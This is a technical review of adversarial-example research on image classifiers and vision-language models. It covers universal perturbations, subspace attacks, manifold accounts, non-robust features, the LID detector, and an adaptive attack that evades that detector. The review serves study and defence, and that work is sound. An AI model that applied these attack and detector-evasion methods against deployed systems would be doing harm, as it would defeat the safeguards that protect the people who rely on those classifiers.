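The shortest step from an image to the decision boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, so it points along the boundary's normal there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed this step for many images on CaffeNet, scaled each step to length 1, and made the steps the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how much the columns concentrate along a few perpendicular directions. They fell quickly, whereas they would decline slowly if the normals were unrelated. Most of the normals therefore lie approximately in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the roughly 150,000 of the input.

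To test this, the team drew a random vector, of the same length as before, from the span of the 100 leading directions. It changed nearly 38% of the labels on images not used to find those directions, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. The algorithm changes 85% because it searches for the best direction instead of drawing one at random.

Correlated normals to the decision boundary only partly explain why one perturbation can fool a classifier on many inputs. A linear classifier with two equally common classes has the same normal everywhere, yet adding a vector v along that normal to every image fools it on at most half of them, because v pushes images of the other class deeper into their own region. Those images have to be moved along −v instead.

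In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) derived a limit on how large a perturbation must be to change the labels of most images when the decision boundaries are flat. Suppose that every image lies at distance 1 from a flat boundary and that all the normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then there is a vector v, with length of order √m, such that v or −v changes the label of most images. Random noise would need a length of order √d, where d is the input dimension. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is at most L − 1. In deep networks the normals spread over more dimensions than there are classes, and the resulting limit is too loose to explain perturbations as small as the ones the team had found.

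If the boundary curves towards the picture, a sideways step can cross it despite having almost no component along the normal, and so can the opposite step. The researchers proved that if the boundaries around most images curve this way along most directions of one m-dimensional subspace, with curvature of at least κ, then a single vector of length about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ changes most labels. They report that deep networks have such shared directions and that random vectors from the subspace work well as universal perturbations. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curves away from the picture on average, which is compatible with this result because the proof requires curvature towards the picture in only one small subspace.

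### Viable subspaces

An attacker can also fix a subspace of several dimensions and choose a different step within it for each image. Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, define when this is promising. They consider a classifier with two classes and a score f that is positive on the class under attack. Let η(x) be the gradient of f at x, scaled to length 1, and let Π be the projection onto the subspace V. For numbers α and ρ between 0 and 1, V is adversarially viable if

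P(‖Πη(X)‖₂ ≥ α) ≥ 1 − ρ

where X is a random image from the attacked class. In other words, V captures at least a fraction α of the gradient's length for all but a share ρ of the images.

A random subspace of k dimensions usually captures about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, and the paper bounds how often it captures much less. For any t between 0 and √(k/d), the subspace is viable with α = √(k/d) − t and ρ = 2e^(−t²d/2). For an ImageNet picture of the usual size, d is 150,528. A random subspace with 1% as many dimensions usually captures about a tenth of the gradient's length, and setting t = 0.01 in the formula shows that it captures at least 0.09 of the length for all but about 0.1% of images. An attacker can pick such a subspace without knowing anything about the classifier. SimBA, a black-box attack that Dohmatob and colleagues cite as motivation, changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen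 coordinates of an ImageNet picture and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

An attacker who can compute gradients can do better. Let Σ be the average of ηηᵀ over the attacked class, a d × d matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1. The eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues span the k-dimensional subspace that captures the most of the squared gradient on average, and the amount captured is the sum of those eigenvalues, sₖ. This subspace is viable for any α below √sₖ, with

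ρ = (1 − sₖ)/(1 − α²)

The proof uses the fact that the squared captured length lies between 0 and 1 and averages sₖ. If it fell below α² for too many images, the average would be below sₖ even if it equalled 1 for all the others. With sₖ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, ρ is about 0.13, so the subspace captures at least half of the gradient's length for 87% of images.

The paper calls Σ a covariance matrix, and its experiments subtract the average gradient direction before computing Σ. This can discard the most useful direction. For example, a linear score has the same gradient at every input, so subtracting the average leaves only zeros.

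On a network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 8, the largest eigenvalue was nevertheless much larger than the rest. When its eigenvector was used as a universal perturbation on separate test digits, the fooling rate rose rapidly with the allowed size of the perturbation. This supports a method by Khrulkov and Oseledets, which takes universal perturbations from the singular vectors of a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's activations with respect to the pixels. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, the method reaches relatively high fooling rates from a small number of images.

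### From viability to a fooling rate

Viability concerns the gradient at the starting picture, and the attacker still has to reach the boundary. The fooling rate FR(V; ε) is the share of images in the attacked class that some step within V, of l2 length at most ε, carries across it. For score functions with smoothly changing gradients, Dohmatob and colleagues prove that

average FR(V; ε) ≥ P(m(X) ≤ αε/2) − ρ − τ

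where the average is over the choice of V, if V is random.

The margin m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂ would be the distance from x to the boundary if the score were linear. A step within V lowers the score only α times as fast as a step along the gradient, so α multiplies the budget. ρ is the share of images for which V captures too little of the gradient, and τ is the share whose gradient is shorter than a chosen minimum β, so that the score hardly responds to any small step. The bound subtracts both shares because it assumes the attack fails on all those images.

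The factor 1/2 allows for the gradient changing during the step. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and let p be the length of its projection onto V. A step of length s then lowers the score by at least ps − Ls²/2. If s is at most p/L, the second term is at most half the first, so the score falls by at least ps/2. The bound therefore holds only for budgets up to αβ/L.

Suppose α is 0.5, ρ is 0.13 and τ is 0.05. A budget of 4 is then enough for images with a margin of up to 1. If 80% of the images have such a margin, the bound guarantees a fooling rate of 80% − 13% − 5% = 62%, though the true rate may be much higher. If the scores are convex, as linear scores are, and V never captures more than a fraction α of the gradient, the fooling rate is also at most P(m(X) ≤ αε). In that case, apart from the subtracted ρ and τ, the lower bound overstates the necessary budget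 by at most a factor of two.

Piecewise linear networks do not meet the smoothness condition, because their gradient jumps from one linear region to the next. The paper has a separate theorem for networks that are almost linear near each image, but the printed theorem lacks the factor α and contradicts the upper limit for linear scores. Still, the measured fooling rates on the digits stayed above the predicted lower bounds.

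The paper also proves that if the images of a class fill a bounded region evenly, a single perturbation √d times shorter than a typical image can move nearly all of them out of the region. If the region is a ball, the perturbation can point in any direction. Photographs are clearly not spread out this way, since much longer random vectors changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

### How the budget grows as the subspace shrinks

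In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, the shortest step to it within a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(d/m) times the shortest step in the whole d-dimensional space. They checked this on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset, covering MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even with m at one hundredth of d, the average step was within 10% of the prediction.

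The subspace need not look like noise. One demonstration used only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different positions and sizes, which formed a subspace with about one dimension for every 228 in the image. Adding an imperceptible mixture of these words to the image changed its label.

The proof requires curvature to be very low, whereas the explanation of universal perturbations relies on strong curvature along shared directions. Both can be true because there are few such directions and a random subspace mostly misses them. This agrees with the curvatures that Paiton and colleagues measured.

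The dependence on ε√(m/d) that Godfrey and colleagues found for l2 attacks is one case of a law that covers other norms. For an lp budget ε with p greater than 1, the success of PGD in a random subspace V of the input space X is a function of the single quantity

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For l2, q is 2, which gives the square root again. For l-infinity, q is 1, so the budget must grow in proportion to the reduction in dimension.

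Godfrey and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture they drew a new subspace, spanned either by randomly chosen pixel values or by random directions. The curves of attack success rate against ε differed widely between subspace dimensions, but became nearly identical when plotted against the rescaled budget. Success dropped substantially only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the input's dimensions. The success rates include pictures that the network misclassified without any attack (about 27% on ImageNet), so the curves do not start from zero.

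The linear score from the beginning, with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01, shows where the exponent comes from. With every pixel available, an l-infinity budget of 0.01 shifts the score by 1. An attacker confined to a random 10% of the pixels must change each of those 1,000 pixels by 0.1 to produce the same shift. In the l2 norm, the original change had length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, and the new one has length √(1,000 × 0.1²) ≈ 3.2. The attacker therefore needs 10 times the l-infinity budget but only about 3.2 times the l2 budget. The l2 budget grows less because it limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change the remaining pixels more when the others are unavailable, whereas an l-infinity budget limits each pixel separately.

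The l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, is an exception. Against a linear score, the best l1 attack changes only the pixel with the largest weight. Losing that pixel may weaken the attack a lot, depending on how unequal the weights are, while losing other pixels has no effect. The experimental results also differed somewhat from the formula for this norm.

All these figures are for random subspaces, so they understate what a well-chosen subspace can do, as Godfrey and colleagues point out. The k leading eigenvectors capture a share sₖ of the squared gradient. This share is at least k/d, the average for a random k-dimensional subspace, and may be close to 1 even when k is small. A defender who restricts an attacker to a random 1% of the dimensions raises the necessary l2 budget tenfold, but the increase may be slight if the attacker can choose the 1%.

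### Subspaces inside vision-language models

Shared subspaces can also lie in a network's activations instead of the input pixels. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take a picture and a written prompt and answer in text. Many steps in such a model multiply a vector of activations by a fixed matrix. Each matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its right singular vectors, and scales the activation vector by a different factor along each one. The factor is close to zero along the bottom singular vectors, so the matrix almost erases any part of the activation vector that lies along them.

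Their attack, SSGRA, changes the picture so that the activations at selected layers turn towards these bottom directions, which weakens the information about the picture as it passes through those layers. A second term in the attack's objective pushes the activations away from their original values, but the best setting for Qwen2.5-VL, one of the three models, omitted this term.

The team asked each model what 100 ImageNet pictures showed, using l-infinity attack budgets between 0.002 and 0.005. They compared the answers before and after the attack using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording. The table shows how much further SSGRA lowered these scores than the strongest of six other attacks. The last column gives the share of the matrices outside the attention layers whose smallest singular value was below 0.001.

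| Model | Further fall in BERTScore | Further fall in ROUGE-L | Matrices with a near-zero singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.9–19.7% | 30.5–97.9% | 24.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | up to 7.5% | up to 18.9% | 27.7% |
| Gemma 3 | up to 0.8% | up to 3.1% | 12.2% |

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to the share of matrices given in the last column. This explanation fits Gemma 3, but LLaVA-1.5 has a larger share of such matrices than Qwen2.5-VL and was affected much less. With only three models, the link is a conjecture.

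Two results give better evidence that the bottom directions themselves matter. On Qwen2.5-VL, steering the activations towards the top singular vectors instead did only minor damage. An existing attack also moved activations towards the bottom directions in some of the feed-forward layers, though not in the attention layers, even though its objective has no term that rewards this.

The universal perturbations above exploit pixel directions to which a network is unusually sensitive, and an attacker needs images to find them. A layer barely responds to its bottom singular directions, by contrast, and anyone with the weights can compute them without images. The target inside the network is the same for every picture, but the attacker must still compute a separate change to each picture's pixels, which takes up to 1,000 optimisation steps and full access to the model. The researchers did not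 test whether these changes transfer to other models. The work therefore extends the idea of a shared subspace to current models but does not give an attacker a reusable perturbation.

### A pattern prepared in advance

With a universal perturbation, an attacker can do all the heavy computation before the attack. An attacker with access to a camera's output then only has to add the stored pattern to each frame, which takes one addition per pixel value and no gradients. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) stresses that these perturbations can fool a model on the fly, on images the attacker has never seen. A fixed subspace of several dimensions saves less work because the attacker must still find a good combination of its directions for each frame, but this search is much smaller than one over the full input space.

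Reusing a pattern also makes it easier to detect, because it stays the same while the scene changes from frame to frame, and a defender can learn in advance what to look for. The defence in that paper uses a network in front of the classifier to remove the pattern and a detector to examine what the network removed.

A list of known patterns would not be enough, however. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five nearly orthogonal patterns for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training images, so an attacker can prepare several patterns and switch between them. Retraining VGG-F on images altered with ten known patterns helped only a little. A newly computed pattern still changed 76.2% of the network's labels, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, the figure was 80.0%.

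## Do adversarial inputs lie off the data?

Because a list of known patterns is not enough, many detectors rely on the assumption that natural inputs occupy a small part of input space and adversarial inputs fall outside it.

### A circle in 500 dimensions

Almost every arrangement of 784 greyscale pixels looks like static. Images of digits differ from one another in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and shape. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on or near a data manifold, a smooth set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

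A circle on a sheet of paper is a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space. At any point on it, the tangent direction runs along the circle, and the normal direction runs straight towards or away from the centre. Codimension is the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the manifold, here 2 − 1 = 1. If the same circle sits in a space of 500 dimensions, its codimension is 499. Each point still has one tangent direction but now has 499 independent normal directions, 498 of which leave the sheet of paper.

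Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a main reason adversarial examples are so common is high codimension, meaning that the data lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A classifier can label every point on the manifold correctly and still mislabel points just off it. To withstand changes of size up to ε, it must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, which has as many dimensions as the whole space. Suppose the manifold is a flat square, and the training points form a grid just dense enough for balls of radius ε around them to cover the square. By their formula, the balls fill at most π/d of the tube in d dimensions, which is 0.6% when d is 500. Adversarial training that succeeds in every ball can therefore leave most of the tube unprotected.

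One experiment tested the effect of codimension on two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, one per class, with 1,000 training points on each. As the number of empty dimensions around the circles grew, normally trained networks became steadily easier to fool, although the data stayed the same. This is good evidence that the extra dimensions make networks more vulnerable.

They also measured the angle between FGSM perturbations and the normal space, the set of all combinations of normal directions. The last column of the table gives the calculated probability that a random direction would come as close.

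| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

These angles are weaker evidence than they look. In codimension 1, the only normal direction is the radial one, which also leads straight to the other circle, so any sensible classifier would produce a high figure. In codimension 500, nearly every direction is close to the normal space, and the attacks were slightly farther from it than random directions would be.

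### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that the decision boundary moves close to the whole image manifold early in training, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. In this model, the shortest path across the boundary is a tiny step perpendicular to the manifold, whereas reaching real images of the other class would take a large move along it. This would explain why adversarial changes are so small and why they look like noise instead of the target class.

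In a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off, as the model predicts. To test the directions of attacks, the team estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. A slight change to one entry of the code moves the reconstruction in one direction, and the team used these directions to approximate the tangent directions. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet autoencoders each covered only two classes.

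| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the estimated manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of a PGD change divided by the length of its on-manifold part | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random vector | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Length of an attack confined to the manifold, relative to an unrestricted one | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
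| Length of an attack confined to normal directions, relative to an unrestricted one | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Shamir and colleagues conclude that networks mainly use off-manifold directions, but the comparison with random vectors makes this hard to accept as a finding about networks. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the attacks avoided the manifold more than expected by chance. On MNIST, they followed it about twice as closely as expected by chance.

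The attack lengths have the same problem. If the tangent directions were random, an attack confined to them should need 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times the usual length, according to the results of Fawzi and colleagues on random subspaces. An attack that avoided them should need only 1% or 2% more than usual. The measured lengths are mostly close to these predictions, so they show that the estimated manifold has few dimensions, which is enough to make most adversarial changes mostly off-manifold. They hardly show that the classifier is especially sensitive in the normal directions.

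The pictures are more convincing, because the on-manifold part of a change was usually meaningful to a person, while the off-manifold part looked like noise. For example, the on-manifold part opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2, and coloured the grass under an aeroplane blue to turn the aeroplane into a ship.

The autoencoder also gives only a rough estimate of where the manifold lies. Its reconstructions were on average 2.1, 7.9 and 38.8 away from the original images in the l2 norm, while the unrestricted attacks had average lengths of about 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15. The paper also lists mean squared errors that imply smaller distances, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet even these are larger than the attacks. When the reconstruction error on clean images is larger than the attack, the autoencoder can't reliably identify which images have left the manifold.

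### Weights that training never changes

The firmest support for the off-manifold account is a proof about a simple case. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, consider a network with m hidden units and the output

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(wᵢ·x, 0)

Each unit multiplies the input by its weights wᵢ and passes the result on if it is positive. The sign of N(x) gives the predicted class. Training adjusts the wᵢ and leaves the uᵢ fixed. All the data lie in a flat subspace P of the d-dimensional input space, and P has ℓ normal directions.

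Each training step changes wᵢ by a combination of training inputs. Those inputs all lie in P, so the change does too, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P keeps the random values it had before training. These leftover weights have no effect on the data, but they respond as soon as an input leaves P. At a point of P where k of the m units are active, the part of the gradient perpendicular to P has a length of at least

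√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and 90% of the directions are normal, this is about 0.47. That is large for inputs whose values are around 1, because such an input has a length of about √d, or 28 in 784 dimensions, while the output at the training points nearest the boundary stays small. A short step off P may then be enough to change the sign of the output.

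A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a short step succeeds, so Melamed and colleagues prove separately that such a step exists. They also show that one direction works for every point in P, if the attacker adds it for one class and subtracts it for the other. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), so even a network with 100 hidden units would need tens of thousands of normal directions.

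They prove that two changes to training reduce the large off-subspace gradient. The first is to start from smaller random weights. If their variance is of order 1/d² instead of the usual 1/d, the gradient is at most 1/√d, and an attacker relying on it would need a change about as large as the input. The second is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With step size η and penalty λ, it multiplies the leftover weights by (1 − ηλ) at each step, so they shrink towards zero.

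The usual amount of regularisation is far too weak for this. Shamir and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier trained for about 12,000 steps with a step size of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.0001. By the formula, that training shrinks the leftover weights by about 1%. Reducing the gradient to 1/√d would take more than 3.6 million steps at those settings.

Melamed and colleagues also tried smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, with MNIST digits compressed to 32 dimensions. The decision boundary moved further from the data, both in directions normal to those 32 dimensions and when attacks could go in any direction. Attacks within the 32 dimensions remained almost as easy as before, so smaller starting weights address only the off-manifold part of the problem.

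Real images only approximately satisfy the assumptions. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the data still vary a little in the other directions, so training changes the weights along them too. Whether the result extends to curved manifolds is an open problem.

### Errors on the manifold itself

Adversarial examples can also lie on the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, by rotating, scaling, shearing and shifting the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They first ran an ordinary PGD attack and found that the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial image was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

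They then attacked the settings that generate a letter, such as its rotation and scale, rather than its individual pixels. Every resulting image is a valid letter of the same class. The attack still found misclassified images, but with much more difficulty. For two other datasets, the team had to learn the manifold with a generative network. Changes that caused misclassification there included removing the tail of a handwritten 8 and the collar of a pullover.

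Stutz and colleagues argue that these on-manifold examples are ordinary generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on valid inputs that the classifier hasn't seen. When they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while ordinary attacks on the letters succeeded about as often as before.

A classifier can have adversarial errors on the data itself even when it makes none in random testing. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then ran PGD but pulled each step back onto the sphere, so that the point never left the data. On the inner sphere, this found errors at an average distance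 of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least one half, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. The errors stay furthest from the other points if they form a single cap around a pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost that far.

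Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that these spheres were undersampled, and that adversarial examples exist even when a classifier is correct everywhere on the manifold. Both results can be true because they concern different shapes. A sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 tangent directions and one normal direction, while their circle has one tangent direction and up to 500 normal ones. Photographs don't closely resemble either shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere argument probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, partly because real images may lie near a structured, low-dimensional manifold. The sphere experiment does refute the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the data.

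### Fragile but real features

Another objection is that the "noise" in an adversarial change may be a real pattern in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means it helps predict the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A non-robust feature is useful on clean data but fails this test. Normal training rewards any feature that improves accuracy, including patterns too faint for people to notice.

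"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial changes carry real information about a class by training a network on apparently wrong labels. Each training picture was altered slightly so that an ordinary classifier put it in another class, and was then relabelled with that class. For example, a picture of a dog that the classifier now took for a cat was labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures was still fairly accurate on normal, correctly labelled test pictures, so it must have learned something from the small changes that also holds for real cats. This would also explain why adversarial inputs made for one network often fool another, because networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile features.

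The result is hard to reconcile with a purely off-manifold account. If clean images didn't vary at all in the directions the attack used, a network that relied on those directions would have to guess on clean images. At least part of the change must therefore lie along the manifold. The altered picture as a whole may still be off the manifold, since a dog with the faint texture of a cat may never appear in a real photograph.

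Shamir and colleagues explain the same experiment geometrically. They propose that the attack pushes all the dog images down through the boundary and all the cat images up. The new network then fits its boundary to the displaced images, and this boundary resembles the original one. However, a flat boundary along the original manifold would also separate the displaced images perfectly, and clean images would lie exactly on it. The explanation therefore works only if training produces a dimpled boundary rather than this simpler one, and the paper supports that assumption with a diagram, not a measurement.

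Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples do not use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls these examples "bugs" and tries to measure how common they are. For each network they attacked, the researchers trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights. If an attack changed the four networks' average output about as much as a real change of class would, they attributed it to features of the data. If the average hardly changed, they counted the attack as a bug of the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful attacks with small budgets were bugs, while most with larger budgets used features.

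The two kinds also responded differently to small random crops, rotations and colour changes. With a budget of 16 brightness levels, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label after these changes. Of the examples built not to transfer, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% returned to the original label.

This evidence, the most recent on the question, suggests that neither account covers every attack. But the score measures transfer between similar networks, which is only a proxy for the use of data features. Crawford and colleagues also expect most examples to fall on a continuum between the two kinds, and they did not measure distance from the manifold.

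### What distance from the data can reveal

Most unrestricted attacks have a large off-manifold component, which a detector can look for by measuring distance from the data. Harmless noise has one too, because almost all of a random change points away from a low-dimensional manifold, so distance from the data alone does not show that an input is adversarial.

A small distance from the data, on the other hand, does not show that an input is safe. The misclassified letters and sphere points were all valid data. On CIFAR-10, the changes made by the attack confined to the estimated manifold had an average length of 1.87. Spread evenly over the picture, that is about nine brightness levels per value, compared with between one and two for the unrestricted attack. An attacker forced to stay near the data therefore has to change the picture more, but can still succeed.

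In practice, the attacker only needs an input that fits the detector's estimate of the manifold, and the error in that estimate may be larger than the adversarial perturbation. Some detectors, such as LID, examine each input's neighbours instead of modelling the manifold explicitly, but they still depend on adversarial inputs having unusual neighbourhoods.

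## Can the geometry around an input show that it is adversarial?

The best-known detector that examines an input's neighbours, by Ma and colleagues, uses the rate at which they accumulate with distance.

### Dimension from the growth of neighbours

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, or 2², and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8, or 2³. The exponent is the dimension. If the volume grows from V₁ to V₂ as the radius grows from r₁ to r₂, the dimension is

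m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

A set of data points has no volume, but one can count the points instead. If the data cover a flat sheet evenly, the number of points within a distance r of a point on the sheet grows in proportion to r². The formula then gives 2, even if the sheet lies in a space of 500 dimensions.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) replaces the count with a probability. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within a distance r of the input x. Comparing F at r with F at the slightly larger distance (1 + ε)r, and letting ε shrink to zero, gives

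LID(r) = lim ln(F((1 + ε)r) / F(r)) / ln(1 + ε) = r·F′(r) / F(r)

LID(r) is roughly the percentage by which F grows when r grows by 1%. If F(r) = c·rᵐ, then F′(r) = c·m·rᵐ⁻¹ and LID(r) is exactly m. The LID at x is the limit of LID(r) as r goes to zero.

Nobody knows F for real data, so Ma and colleagues estimate the LID from the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₖ to the k nearest neighbours. Suppose that F follows a power law up to the distance rₖ. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the observed distances is then k·ln m + (m − 1)·Σ ln(rᵢ/rₖ). Setting its derivative to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate:

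LID ≈ −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ/rₖ) ]⁻¹

For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of each distance divided by the largest are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, so the estimated dimension is about 1.7. For distances of 3.0, 3.4, 3.8 and 4.0, the average is −0.125 and the estimate is about 8.0. The furthest neighbour is equally far away in both cases, but in the second case all four neighbours are at distances between 3 and 4. Similarly, nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

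Multiplying all of a point's distances to its neighbours by ten lowers the density around it but leaves its LID estimate unchanged, so LID and density are different measures. Ma and colleagues give an example of an adversarial point and a normal point with the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average neighbour distance and the same estimated density. The LID estimate is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal point.

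The estimate also rises when a point moves off the data manifold. Suppose the point with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 lies on a flat sheet with them, then moves 3 units straight off the sheet. The distances become 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5.0, and the estimate rises from 1.7 to 4.2. Ma and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to have higher estimates because attacks usually move inputs off the data manifold. They also expect the neighbours of an adversarial input to come from several manifolds, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

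This argument is informal, because a point off the manifold has no data within some small distance, so F is zero there and the limit that defines LID doesn't exist. The detector instead uses the estimate, which depends on neighbours that may be quite far away.

### The detector and its scores

Ma and colleagues built the detector in four steps:

1. They divided normal images into minibatches of 100. For each image they made an adversarial copy and a noisy copy, with noise of the same size as the attack.
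2. They passed all three versions through the classifier and recorded the activations at every layer. The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers, counting the input and steps such as pooling separately.
3. At each layer, they measured the distances from each version to the normal images in its minibatch and estimated the LID from the nearest 20. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they used 30.
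4. They trained a logistic regression on the resulting list of LID values, one per layer, to separate the adversarial copies from the normal and noisy ones. Logistic regression gives each layer a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability.

For a new input, the detector repeats the second and third steps, using a minibatch of normal training images for comparison, and applies the weights.

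The detector was tested on five attacks. FGM is a one-step gradient attack closely related to FGSM. BIM repeats such steps and has two versions, BIM-a, which stops at the first error, and BIM-b, which stops after 50 steps. JSMA changes a few influential pixels, two at a time. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest l2 change that causes an error. The table gives the AUC for a detector trained and tested on the same attack, and the last column gives the AUC for one trained only on FGM.

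| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, trained on FGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 0.969 | 0.976 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| BIM-a | 0.996 | 0.876 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| BIM-b | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.916 |
| JSMA | 0.922 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.899 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.933 |

LID detected adversarial inputs better than kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty, alone or combined, for every attack and dataset tested. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the classifier's output varies when random units are switched off.

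The last column was the most encouraging result, because it suggested that a defender could train on a simple attack and still catch more complex ones. Bayesian uncertainty trained on FGM failed badly on BIM-b. Its AUC of 0.027 means that it ranked adversarial images as less suspicious than normal ones almost every time. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attack's 50 steps take an image so far past the decision boundary that the network gives the wrong answer with unusually high confidence. LID's performance also depended on how far past the boundary an attack went.

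### An adaptive test that could not succeed

Ma and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. They took the Carlini–Wagner attack and added a term for LID to the quantity it minimises:

‖x − x′‖₂² + α · [ ℓ(x′) + ℓ(LID(x′)) ]

The first term of the attack's objective keeps the change small, the second rewards a wrong answer, and the third rewards a low LID in the layer before the final probabilities. The attack failed on all 1,000 images against the full detector. Against a simpler detector that used only that layer, it failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. The team concluded that including LID in the attack does not make detection harder.

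Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took the same figures as evidence that the attack was broken. The attack could change an image by any amount, so in principle it could have turned a picture of a cat into an ordinary picture of a dog, with an ordinary LID. An attack with that much freedom should always succeed, so a failure means that the search got stuck.

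They traced the problem to changes in an image's nearest neighbours. The gradient of the LID term is based only on the distances to the current neighbours, but other images replace these as the image changes, and the best way to reach a low LID may be to move towards a completely different set. Following the gradient therefore produced images that either no longer fooled the classifier or still had a suspicious LID.

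Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector instead of trying to repair this attack. They attacked only the classifier, but required it to be highly confident in the wrong label. With an l-infinity bound of 0.015, or about four brightness levels out of 256, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as harmless, almost the same as the 98% it passed of unaltered test images.

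The summary table in the same paper gives an accuracy of 5% at a budget of 0.031. A larger budget can't help the defender, so the two figures probably measure different things. The 5% would fit if it also included the roughly 3% of adversarial images that the detector caught, but the paper doesn't say so.

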